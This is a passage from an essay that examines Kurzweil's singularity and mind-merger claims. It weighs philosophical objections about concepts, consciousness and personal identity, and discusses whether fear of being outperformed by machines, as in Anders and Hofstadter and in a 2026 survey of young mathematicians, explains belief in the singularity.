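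Growth data can support the second step. Kurzweil argued that errors in estimating the brain's complexity hardly matter, because if the brain were a thousand times more complex, computers would match it only about nine years later. But he got that figure from a formula in which growth accelerates. At the doubling time of two and a half years that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, the delay would be 25 years.

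Matching the brain's speed doesn't produce a mind, though. Supercomputers reached 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2012 and 2013, but nobody could hold a conversation with them. Kurzweil had allowed for this by calling hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". In a *Forbes* article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he said the controversy had moved to the algorithms.

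He expected to find the algorithms in the brain. Researchers would scan frozen brains slice by slice. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through living people's capillaries and record every connection from close up. He thought the brain's basic design would be manageable, because the genome holds only about 100 million bytes of information once the repetition is removed. He also cited early results. In one, researchers in San Diego wired electronic neurons into a network of spiny lobster neurons, and the mixed network behaved like a wholly biological one.

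AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's case that the software would arrive in time. He argued that the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year, that databases of brain data were growing as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never compares this pace with that of hardware. Brain data can also grow quickly without a matching growth in understanding.

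AI developers mostly made progress without copying the brain. The systems that now write software and prove theorems came from training artificial neural networks on enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had also mentioned this possibility, predicting in 2001 that computers would read the world's literature on their own, but he found brain scanning more compelling. Machines can therefore surpass people without the third step. Uploading a person's mind into a computer still depends on it, because the person's brain must first be recorded.

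The fourth and fifth steps do not follow from any growth curve. Kurzweil estimates that all human brains together perform 10^26 calculations per second, a total that barely changes while the machines' total keeps rising. In the calculation AI Impacts sets out, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines then perform as many calculations per second as all human brains combined.

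It is fair to compare the two totals, but merger requires both to belong to the same minds. Suppose a person connects her brain to a computer a thousand times as fast. Either 99.9 per cent of her mind is now nonbiological, or she has a very good tool. The number of calculations is the same in both cases, so we need a theory of what makes something part of a mind to tell them apart. The New York Review of Books quotes an even bolder forecast of his, "We will be software, not hardware". That forecast also needs a theory of what makes someone the same person over time.

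Kurzweil would still call the result human because human civilisation produced it. By that test, machines would count as human even if everyone had died without merging with them. He can define the word that way, but his definition offers little to readers who hope to be part of that future themselves.

### Can a pattern recogniser have a concept?

In *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, a First Things review of Kurzweil's 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, the philosopher Edward Feser argues that Kurzweil's theory leaves out thought itself. He starts from a distinction Aristotle and Aquinas drew between concepts and phantasms, or mental images. A mental image of a triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene, whereas the concept of a triangle covers them all. Concepts are also exact, but nothing in the image of a black isosceles triangle determines whether it stands for all triangles, only black ones,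 or a dunce cap.

According to Kurzweil, the brain is a hierarchy of pattern recognisers. Some respond to lines and loops, others to letters made of lines and loops, and others to whole words such as PEAR. Feser objects that the recogniser for PEAR could represent the fruit, the word, or any set of shapes that looks like the word. He argues that connecting it to more recognisers doesn't settle which, because they need interpreting too. He concludes that no material process can amount to abstract thought.

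This argument applies to brains as much as to computers. Feser accepts this and holds that abstract thought is not a process in the brain. Anyone who believes that neurons produce thought must reject one of his premises, whatever they think of AI.

Functionalism offers a way to do so. It defines a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what it leads someone to do, regardless of the material involved. On this view, a system has the concept of a triangle if it recognises triangles of every shape, infers that their angles add up to 180 degrees, and doesn't infer this about dunce caps. An image alone does none of that. Feser answers that any set of causes and effects still fits more than one interpretation. He mentions W. V. O. Quine and Daniel Dennett among those who have made similar points, and says that the more materialist of these philosophers would conclude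 that human thoughts have no exact content either. If they are right, people and machines don't differ in this respect.

Recent mathematics also makes Feser's view harder to hold. He says animals can't do science or philosophy because they lack concepts. Yet Alpöge, working with Claude, found a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, an infinite family of functions. Either Claude has the concepts this work requires, or the work requires less than Feser supposed. He could reply that the symbols have meaning only for the people who read them. That would protect his account of thought, but the account would no longer imply a limit on what machines can achieve.

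Feser also argues that a computer model of a mind is only a simulation, just as a computer model of a plant is not a plant. The best-known version of this objection is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols, but doesn't understand the answers. Functionalists reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* notes that Kurzweil spent ten pages of his 2005 book rebutting Searle.

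A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated plant makes no sugar. Solving problems is like adding, since a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. Experience may be more like making sugar, in which case the objection that a simulation is not the real thing would still apply.

In *AI and the Singularity*, Logan and Braga (2020) argue that no computer can match human intelligence, which includes curiosity, imagination, purpose, wisdom and humour. They think machines can't have these because machines have no sense of self. They adopt Terrence Deacon's definition of information as "about something for something toward some end". By this definition, a computer has signals but no information, because nothing matters to it.

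They admit that they chose their list of characteristics subjectively. They fear that people will lower the standard for intelligence until machines can meet it, and will then value imagination and wisdom less. This fear is reasonable, but it concerns what people should value and doesn't establish a limit on what machines can do. They also compare human and machine intelligence to apples and oranges, so that neither can be called greater. This is inconsistent with their insistence that machine intelligence can never exceed human intelligence.

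Logan and Braga's main example comes from astronomy. An automated program rejected a signal at one gravitational-wave detector because of a glitch. The physicist Reed Essick found the signal by going through the data by hand, which saved the first observation of two neutron stars merging. Logan and Braga infer from this that AI will never entirely replace human intelligence. The episode is a good reason to check automated results, but one program's mistake can't establish a limit on every later program.

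Felten avoids the dispute in his posts for Princeton CITP by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour and leaving consciousness aside. This suits his purpose because he is asking how fast machines will improve. But anyone who adopts his definition can't then treat that improvement as evidence of an inner life.

### A scientist that feels nothing

If a machine made better discoveries than any living scientist in every field, including computer design, but had no conscious experience, it could still start an intelligence explosion, transform the economy, and fill journals with results that nobody could follow. It would have surpassed people in every practical sense. But Kurzweil promises that merging with machines will expand people's consciousness, and this machine would not expand anyone's.

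A functionalist can believe that silicon could support consciousness and still accept that a machine might make brilliant discoveries without being conscious. Functionalism implies that a machine is conscious if its internal organisation matches a conscious person's in the relevant ways, but two systems can give the same answers by different means. For example, one calculator might multiply two numbers step by step while another looks up the answer in a table.

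In 2001 Kurzweil agreed that no objective test could settle whether a machine was conscious. He expected people to believe machines that claimed to be conscious, because the machines would be intelligent enough to be convincing and would get angry if doubted. He called this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument".

### One neuron at a time

Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons with electronic ones, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the old one did. (To replace 100 billion neurons in a year, they would have to replace more than 3,000 a second.) Her friends notice no difference, and she says she feels the same as ever.

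Chalmers uses a case like this in his 2010 paper to argue that an uploaded mind would be conscious. If the replacement destroyed her consciousness, she would lose it either suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between rich experience and none. A gradual loss would mean that halfway through, she had only faint experiences but sincerely insisted, with her reasoning intact, that colours were as bright as before. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that she would probably stay conscious throughout.

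The argument is good but not a proof. Because the new neurons do exactly what the old ones did, she would say the same things whatever happened to her experience. A critic can accept that she might be badly mistaken about her own mind. That would be a strange mistake, but the case doesn't rule it out.

A further question is whether she would still be the same person. Kurzweil considered this in 2001, using himself as the example, and left it unsolved. If someone scanned him in his sleep and built an electronic copy, the copy would share his memories, but he would still be there when he woke, and he would not accept that his old brain was no longer needed. Replacing his brain gradually seems different, because at every stage there is only one Kurzweil, and he feels fine. Yet the result is the same as making a copy and destroying the original. But the body replaces its own particles all the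 time, and nobody regards that as death.

Chalmers's optimistic argument is that if replacing 1 per cent of someone's brain leaves them the same person, then replacing all of it, 1 per cent at a time, should too. Arguments from small steps can mislead, however. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

Even if everything goes as Chalmers hopes, the woman is no more intelligent at the end than she was at the start. His argument also requires each new part to do exactly what the old one did, so it doesn't cover Kurzweil's merger, which would add vast new abilities. Someone whose mind grew a millionfold might survive the growth, as a child survives into adulthood, or the growth might produce a different person.

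| Claim | Scientist without experience | Person with replaced neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can surpass people | Supports it | No support |
| Electronic systems can be conscious | No support | Supports it, if Chalmers is right |
| A person can survive a change of material | No support | Supports it, if small steps preserve identity |
| A person can survive becoming vastly more intelligent | No support | No support |

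Kurzweil's merger thesis needs the claim about surviving vastly greater intelligence, which neither case supports.

### What changed in 2024

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil keeps his old dates, including 2029 for human-level AI, but is more specific about the merger of people and AI. He predicts that in the 2030s, devices will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to virtual neurons in the cloud. He says that AI will then be an extension of people rather than their competitor.

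Kurzweil has cut his estimate of the brain's capacity a hundredfold, to 10^14 calculations per second. He also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. His 2001 formula implied an increase of about 220,000-fold over that period, so by his own figures hardware fell short by a factor of about 20. The lower brain estimate more than makes up for that. By the new estimate, a single RTX 4090 graphics card nearly equals a human brain, which mostly shows how little we can learn about minds from such comparisons.

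Kurzweil is bolder about consciousness in the book. The New Republic quotes his view that consciousness probably comes from the way the brain arranges information, so a digital copy needn't include every protein. He compares it to a JPEG, which looks the same on a floppy disk and a flash drive. He leaves the question of how detailed a copy must be to the next two decades of research.

He also writes, in a passage quoted in *The Singularity Is a Mirror* (Morgan, 2025), that the complexity that lets a brain show outward signs of consciousness also gives it an inner life, whether it is made of carbon or silicon. If so, a machine scientist that showed those signs must have experience. But this is a premise about minds, and we can't test it with data on the price of computing. His practical advice, that it is safer to treat something as conscious if it might be, is easier to accept.

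Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil’s manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that the JPEG comparison reduces experience to a data format. The comparison also hides the problem that troubled Kurzweil in 2001. When someone copies a picture, both versions are equally good and nobody minds which is deleted, but a man who wakes up beside his copy would mind very much which of them was deleted.

Sarosiek argues that faster processing doesn't create meaning, which depends on a living body that can be harmed. She cites Chalmers in support because he denies that experience can be reduced to function. But he also expects experience to accompany the right organisation in any material, so he disagrees with her about uploading. She also thinks that an immortal being could no longer see the world as something that matters. But an uploaded mind could still lose a friend or fail at something it cared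 about. It might not be immortal, since Kurzweil admitted in 2001 that a mind stored as a file lasts only as long as someone maintains it.

Morgan accepts that computers are improving and may soon surpass people in many kinds of thinking, but he sees no evidence that people and computers can merge. He calls the idea a category error, arguing that glasses and artificial limbs help a person without the person turning into them.

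Morgan is right that Kurzweil assumes the merger more than he shows it. Cochlear implants carry sound into the brain, and newer implants let paralysed patients send words out, but neither does any of the patient's abstract thinking. Morgan's further claim that merger is impossible rests on his belief that a designing mind gave humans a fixed nature, a premise that computing data don't support either.

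Morgan can consistently believe that machines will surpass people and that nobody will transcend anything, because the two claims depend on different evidence. Comparing machines with people at work is enough to establish the first. To establish transcendence, someone would have to show that a person persists in the enlarged system and experiences what it does. A patient who had reasoned with an implant for years and then switched it off could at least say whether the thoughts had felt like her own or like answers from a machine. Her report would be weak evidence, but it would bear on transcendence, which another thousandfold fall in the price of computing would not.

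## The singularity as fear of being outperformed

Some critics now ask why people find the idea of a singularity so compelling instead of whether one is coming. One answer is that it expresses the anxiety of people who feel their own tools have surpassed them. Someone who predicts that machines will outgrow human understanding by 2045 may mostly be describing how it feels to work beside a computer now.

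People may believe in a singularity because they fear being outperformed, but the forecast could still be correct. Some critics go further and treat the fear as the whole content of the idea, so they see no need to check the forecast. But why people believe something doesn't by itself show that it is false or not worth testing, so these critics need a separate argument for that.

### The man who hid his hands

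Günther Anders described the anxiety about being outperformed by machines in *The Obsolescence of the Human* in 1956, two years before Ulam published von Neumann's remark about a singularity. The book first appeared in English in 2025. Anders was a German-Jewish philosopher who had studied under Martin Heidegger, fled the Nazis in 1933 and later spent fourteen years in the United States. Near the beginning of the book, he describes visiting a technical exhibition in California in 1942 with a man he calls T. Whenever one of the more complicated machines started up, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to have brought such clumsy, outdated instruments among such precise ones.

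Anders called this Promethean shame, after the Titan of Greek myth who made people from clay and stole fire for them. It is the shame people feel at the superior quality of things they have made. As Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* points out, a person can feel it alone with a machine, without any human or divine observer. In Anders's view, T. was ashamed of having been born instead of made. Nobody had designed his hands for a purpose or could replace them with better ones. The shame brings a wish to be like the machine, which can be repaired, upgraded or replaced with an identical one.

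The shame is part of a larger problem that Anders called the Promethean gap. People can make more than they can imagine, and do more than they can feel. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, lists two further gaps in Anders's account, one between knowledge and conscience and one between the manufactured device and the human body. Anders's main example was the hydrogen bomb. People could kill hundreds of thousands at once but couldn't mourn that many or feel enough remorse. The Promethean gap resembles Vinge's prediction horizon, except that Anders thought people had already passed it without superhuman minds, because their products had outgrown their imagination.

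But Anders inferred the shame from T.'s behaviour, and a man who hides his hands at an exhibition might just be bored or cold. Dawsey's more serious objection is that Anders blamed machines for the gap and held that it affects everyone regardless of rank, which ignores who owns the machines and what the owners want from them. The factory worker in Charlie Chaplin's *Modern Times*, who can't keep up with the assembly line and falls into the machinery, may have been more afraid of his boss than ashamed in front of the conveyor belt.

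### Prophecy as confession

In *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz (2019) applies Anders's ideas to AI. She objects to the many commentators who present AI as something nobody can master, and as either a miracle or a horror. In both stories, a superior substitute gradually replaces people, who end up as sources of data or as relics. Schwarz worries that people who expect machines to outclass them may stop feeling responsible for what the machines do. She argues that moral responsibility weakens without exercise, and that people have to train their moral imagination to keep it.

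Anders illustrated this kind of surrender with a story, retold by Political Theology Network, in which General Douglas MacArthur lost control of strategy in the Korean War to an "electronic brain". Historians usually attribute MacArthur's fall to his public quarrel with President Truman, so the story works better as a parable than as history. Schwarz's argument doesn't depend on the story or on whether a singularity is coming, because even if AI did surpass everyone, people would still have chosen to build it.

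Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) applies the psychological reading to the singularity itself, treating it as an expression of "the anxieties and hopes of an age". The essay argues that asking whether Kurzweil's forecast is accurate misunderstands prophecy, since nobody in 1914, not even H. G. Wells, could have predicted the next hundred years. In its view, science fiction still accurately records what its writers and admirers think about human beings, and the singularity is valuable for the same reason. The essay calls the singularity an indiscretion that its author has disguised as nonfiction.

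But Kurzweil published figures with dates attached, which novelists rarely do. Anyone can therefore check his forecast, as they couldn't if it were only a confession, and hardware has run a few years behind it. The essay may be right about why readers enjoy the forecast, but it gives no reason to exempt the forecast from checking.

### Eclipsed and outpaced

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self could arise from lifeless parts. In 2014 he told a room of Google engineers that he was terrified, as his former student Melanie Mitchell describes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He feared that intelligence, creativity and perhaps consciousness would turn out to be too easy to produce, not that machines would be malicious. A program had already composed music in the style of Chopin that fooled trained musicians.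 He thought that if a set of tricks could do that, the minds he most admired were shallower than he had believed.

By the time of Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), the fear had become personal for Hofstadter. He had grown up with computers that failed at the slightest typing error, and had expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Then machines won at chess and Go, translated text, and wrote poetry. Language models made him feel "diminished" and "extremely inferior". He said that people forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves, and that it almost seemed right for something better to eclipse them. He thought about this prospect nearly every day, and it depressed him.

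Hofstadter was examining the human mind as if it were a faulty product, an attitude Anders would have recognised. His comparison of the mind with AI was also premature. In the same interview, he mentions a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. He felt inferior despite such errors because he was looking at how fast these systems were improving.

The comparison was no longer premature three years later, when Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and Claude had found, 167 years after Riemann proposed it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 a week before the announcement. *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (DeepTech, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had guessed about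 2050 a month before.

Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he supplied the starting point by finding that setting's counterpart in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He grants that it is natural to feel the result as an end, and in his own case as the loss of a guiding light. But his note mostly expresses awe, and he compares what he saw to a dawn across science. He works for the company that makes Claude, which may partly explain his enthusiasm. Still, his reaction is hard to fit with Anders's account, because he was delighted with a machine that had outdone him at the thing he cared about most.

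The proof illustrates the Promethean gap better than Alpöge's feelings do. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to finish it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that by the next day his own computer checks had accepted all 175,187 files and a second, independently written checker had also found no errors. So people knew the proof was right before anyone, including Alpöge, had mastered its mathematics.

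That gap may not last. A shortened version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the first, and the same reader would finish it in three days. Lines of Lean are a poor measure of how hard an argument is to follow. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is already 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Even so, Anders assumed that the imagination stays fixed while products grow, and here people and machines began at once to shrink the product to a size that people could take in.

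### What young mathematicians fear

Few mathematicians were as pleased as Alpöge. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the problem independently for nearly twelve years. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, he hurriedly posted a 940-page manuscript that he considered far from ready.

The best figures on how such events affect people come from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, which three MIT doctoral students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published on 29 October 2026. According to DeepTech, they had planned to survey only fellow students in their department, so that they could write to the faculty about AI. The survey then spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdocs answered it anonymously. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) report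 the main results.

| Question | Gloomier answer | Brighter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics, compared with a few months earlier | lower, 70% | higher, 9% |
| Getting a job that can lead to tenure | harder, 76% | easier, 7% |
| Motivation to do research | less, 77% | more, 10% |
| Using AI for research | dislike it, 55% | like it, 31% |

About 81 per cent had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only 8 per cent had decided to. Asked how they would feel if AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 people chose "very unhappy" and 6 chose "very happy".

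The survey's respondents were volunteers, so the most worried mathematicians may have been the most likely to answer, and most respondents were in the United States. According to the survey, its sample does not represent mathematicians as a whole. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and well before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, so the mood may be worse now.

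It is also unclear how much of this is fear of machines. Mathematicians hate it when a colleague solves their problem first, and we don't know how many of the 86 very unhappy people would be as unhappy about a human rival. Some respondents had stopped talking about unfinished work in case colleagues gave the problem to an AI model. One described a visitor who heard about a problem the group was working on and came back with an AI-generated proof. DeepTech adds that over 60 per cent pay for AI subscriptions themselves, and about 17 per cent spend $200 a month out of modest stipends, mostly because they are afraid of falling behind in the race to publish.

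This supports Dawsey's complaint about Anders. The students dislike the machine but buy it because they are competing for a small number of jobs with people who have it. Unlike T., who hid his hands from the machines, these mathematicians are hiding their problems from one another.

### Salvation, or just not dying

Other critics trace the singularity to much older fears. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. In those texts, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon defeat evil, found a perfect kingdom, and give the faithful glorified bodies so they can enjoy it forever. Moravec and Kurzweil replace evil with the limits of the body, which make people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. In their version, evolution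 guarantees the victory instead of God, and minds that have moved into machines live on in cyberspace. They even expect that enough computing power will resurrect the dead as simulations.

Geraci, a scholar of religion, thinks these beliefs grew out of the religious culture around them, and offers Japan as a contrast. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed ceremonies and workers brought flowers. In 1928, some people prayed to a golden automaton built for the emperor's accession. Robots could take part in sacred life in Japan without anyone having to leave their body.

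The contrast is a problem for explaining the idea of the singularity by Promethean shame alone, because Japan had as many superior machines as any country, so the wish to become one should have been just as common there. But Geraci relies on a handful of episodes and doesn't measure how common each belief is in either culture. A robot arm that welds car doors also may not threaten anyone's idea of what is special about people.

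Some of the parallels would fit almost any hopeful forecast. A surgeon who promises that an operation next month will end years of pain also describes a bad present, a turning point and a better future. Eternal life, new bodies and the return of the dead are harder to explain as coincidence. Kenyon Review adds support for Geraci by pointing out that Kurzweil, like Judaism, Christianity and Islam, promises that the same mind will continue, whereas in Hinduism a new mind and body take over at each rebirth.

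The science journalist John Horgan looks for a simpler motive. When he debated Kurzweil in 2008, he treated the singularity as a joke. In *The Singularity Cult* (2025), he takes it seriously because some of the world's richest men now believe some version of it. In his view, they are too clever to worship God, so they worship technology, which they expect to save them from death. He draws on *More Everything Forever* (2025) by the astrophysicist Adam Becker, which examines superintelligence, immortality and space colonies together, along with the fears and desires of the people who want them. Horgan sees the same appetite in all three, as people who have made billions want more intelligence, more territory and more life.

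### Which diagnosis fits Kurzweil?

Fear of being outperformed explains Hofstadter's view of the singularity well but Kurzweil's poorly. Kurzweil has looked forward to superhuman machines for decades, and he has not publicly expressed shame about his human limitations.

An essay from the Hannah Arendt Center nevertheless applies Anders's theory to Kurzweil's optimism. Anders wrote that people feel like a defective design and would prefer to be a product with interchangeable parts, which the essay describes as a darker version of Kurzweil's vision. Kurzweil's vocabulary does match, since *The Singularity Is Near* calls the human body "version 1.0" and complains about how many ways it can fail. But Anders said that the wish to be a product comes from shame, and Kurzweil shows only the wish. If a critic counts Kurzweil's delight as hidden shame and Hofstadter's despair as open shame, no reaction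 could count against the theory.

The wish to escape death fits Kurzweil better than the fear of being outperformed. His father died when Kurzweil was 22, and out of grief Kurzweil has kept his father's papers for decades in the hope of recreating him. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he describes talking to a chatbot trained on his father's writings.

It also explains why he insists that people and machines will merge, which his growth curves don't support. He wants to live, and machines that merely surpassed people wouldn't help him do that. Knowing his motive doesn't show that any step in his argument is wrong, but it can help a reader guess which steps to check first.

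### From a motive to a falsehood

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. Suppose a nervous patient finds a lump and is sure it is cancer. Her nerves explain why she is sure, but her doctor needs a biopsy to find out whether she is right. Likewise, Kurzweil's grief has no effect on how many calculations a chip performs.

A debunking argument is more careful. In Richard Joyce's example from *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), you discover that someone has slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. You should stop trusting the belief until you have looked it up, because you would have had it whatever happened at Waterloo. Guy Kahane gives the general form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The first premise is that a certain cause explains the belief, and the second is that this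 cause doesn't track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is a weaker claim than that it is false.

Suppose you give a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being right. An expert then endorses it, and you think she would do so 80 per cent of the time if it were right and 20 per cent if it were wrong. Your estimate should rise to 50 per cent. If you then learn that she is so afraid of death that she would have endorsed it either way, her endorsement is no longer evidence and your estimate should return to 20 per cent. Her fear is no reason to go lower, and any evidence that doesn't depend on her still counts.

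Hofstadter's case is a problem for both premises. For most of his life he believed that machines would not eclipse people, and he became afraid when their performance changed his mind, so his fear did not cause the belief. The feeling of being outperformed is also not much like Joyce's pill, since a common cause of the feeling is actually being outperformed. It can be exaggerated, as it was when ChatGPT still failed at odd numbers, but it responds to evidence.

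The debunking argument works better against judgments that the data don't settle. Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI even though hardware had fallen short of his formula and he had cut his estimate of the brain's capacity. He may have had good scientific reasons for the lower estimate, but it is fair to ask why the date stayed the same when the numbers behind it changed.

Sceptics also have motives, and Alan Turing described one in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). One objection he expected to the idea of thinking machines was the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He suspected that it was strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking more than other people do and are readier to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the argument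 deserved a refutation, and suggested consolation instead.

According to the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter energetically criticised the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and many people cited him as an authority, but he had been expressing his fears about AI in private since at least 2014. Perhaps he criticised the models in public to comfort himself. That motive would not affect whether the models gave absurd answers to his questions, and anyone could put the same questions to the next model.

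The same goes for Horgan, who described ChatGPT as automated plagiarism in October 2025. That description looks poor after the Riemann proof a year later, since there was no existing proof to plagiarise. We can say this without knowing anything about his hopes.

### Evidence about motives

All these diagnoses are claims about what causes people to expect a singularity, and psychologists could test them. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people who feel outperformed by machines are more likely to believe that a singularity is coming. Existing questionnaires measure anxiety about AI, including the fear of losing one's job to it, but the scores don't show what a person predicts or whether the anxiety came before the prediction. None of the reported questions from the mathematicians' survey is about a singularity.

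Research on fear of death is slightly more relevant. Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (2018) that people who were more afraid of death were more approving of uploading minds to computers, as Horgan would expect. But whether people approve of uploading doesn't show whether they think it will happen.

Kevin Kelly, the critic of exponential "knees", proposed half-seriously that people predict the singularity for the latest year in which they could still hope to be alive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), using 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, and found no sign of the pattern. Forecasters of every age tended to put the date some 15 to 25 years ahead, which suggests a habit of thought more than a fear of dying. The result counts against the crude theory that fear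 of death determines the dates people predict, but it doesn't rule out that the hope of living longer makes people pay attention to such forecasts.

A better study would follow a group of programmers or mathematicians over time. Researchers could ask how they feel about AI and what they expect from it, then ask again after a new model beats them at part of their own work. If their forecasts change first and their feelings follow, as Hofstadter says happened to him, the belief causes the anxiety.

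### When the machine really is better

Anders was writing about machines that stamped metal and added numbers. Now that AI has proved theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't, the anxiety may be appropriate. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish whether an emotion fits its object from whether it is useful or admirable to feel it. Fear fits something dangerous, even when panicking would make things worse, and shame fits a failing in oneself.

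By that standard, shame at being slower than Claude is hard to justify. Few runners are ashamed that cars overtake them. Hofstadter lists forgetting and self-contradiction among human faults, but they became faults by comparison with a machine that nobody had asked him to match. Anders saw this himself and regarded the shame as a symptom rather than an insight into what people are worth.

Grief and fear are different responses to being outperformed, and whether either is appropriate depends on what the activity is for. Computers have long beaten the best chess players, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, because people play and watch chess for the contest. Railways replaced the porters who carried freight across continents, because customers only wanted the freight delivered. Mathematicians disagree about which of these cases mathematics resembles. Howlett (2026), in *The summer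 AI ate math*, reports that Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices", and that his colleagues should first ask why they do mathematics at all.

In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) defines mathematics as a human practice. He mocks the view that only the output of truths matters, saying that society should then divide its mathematics budget among people, AI models and planks of wood according to how many truths each produced. His definition can't protect anyone's job. But he is describing what would be missing if only machines did mathematics, not predicting what machines will fail to do, so his position differs from the "heads in the sand" objection that Turing described.

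Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want mathematicians to stop competing with machines at producing theorems. They would replace what they call an "ownership culture", in which a career depends on proving things first, with one that rewards understanding, judgment and explanation. Universities would consider talks, discussions and oral examinations as well as papers when hiring. A mathematician who spent a year making the Riemann proof readable would then have done something valuable, and it would matter less that Claude found it first.

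That may be good advice for a department, but it doesn't yet help a student whose next employer counts papers. Etingof and Gerovitch concede that mathematics could not go on in the old way even if AI stopped improving today. A graduate student can therefore fear for her career without believing in a singularity or any further progress, because existing AI models and a hiring committee that is slow to change its rules are enough to justify the fear.
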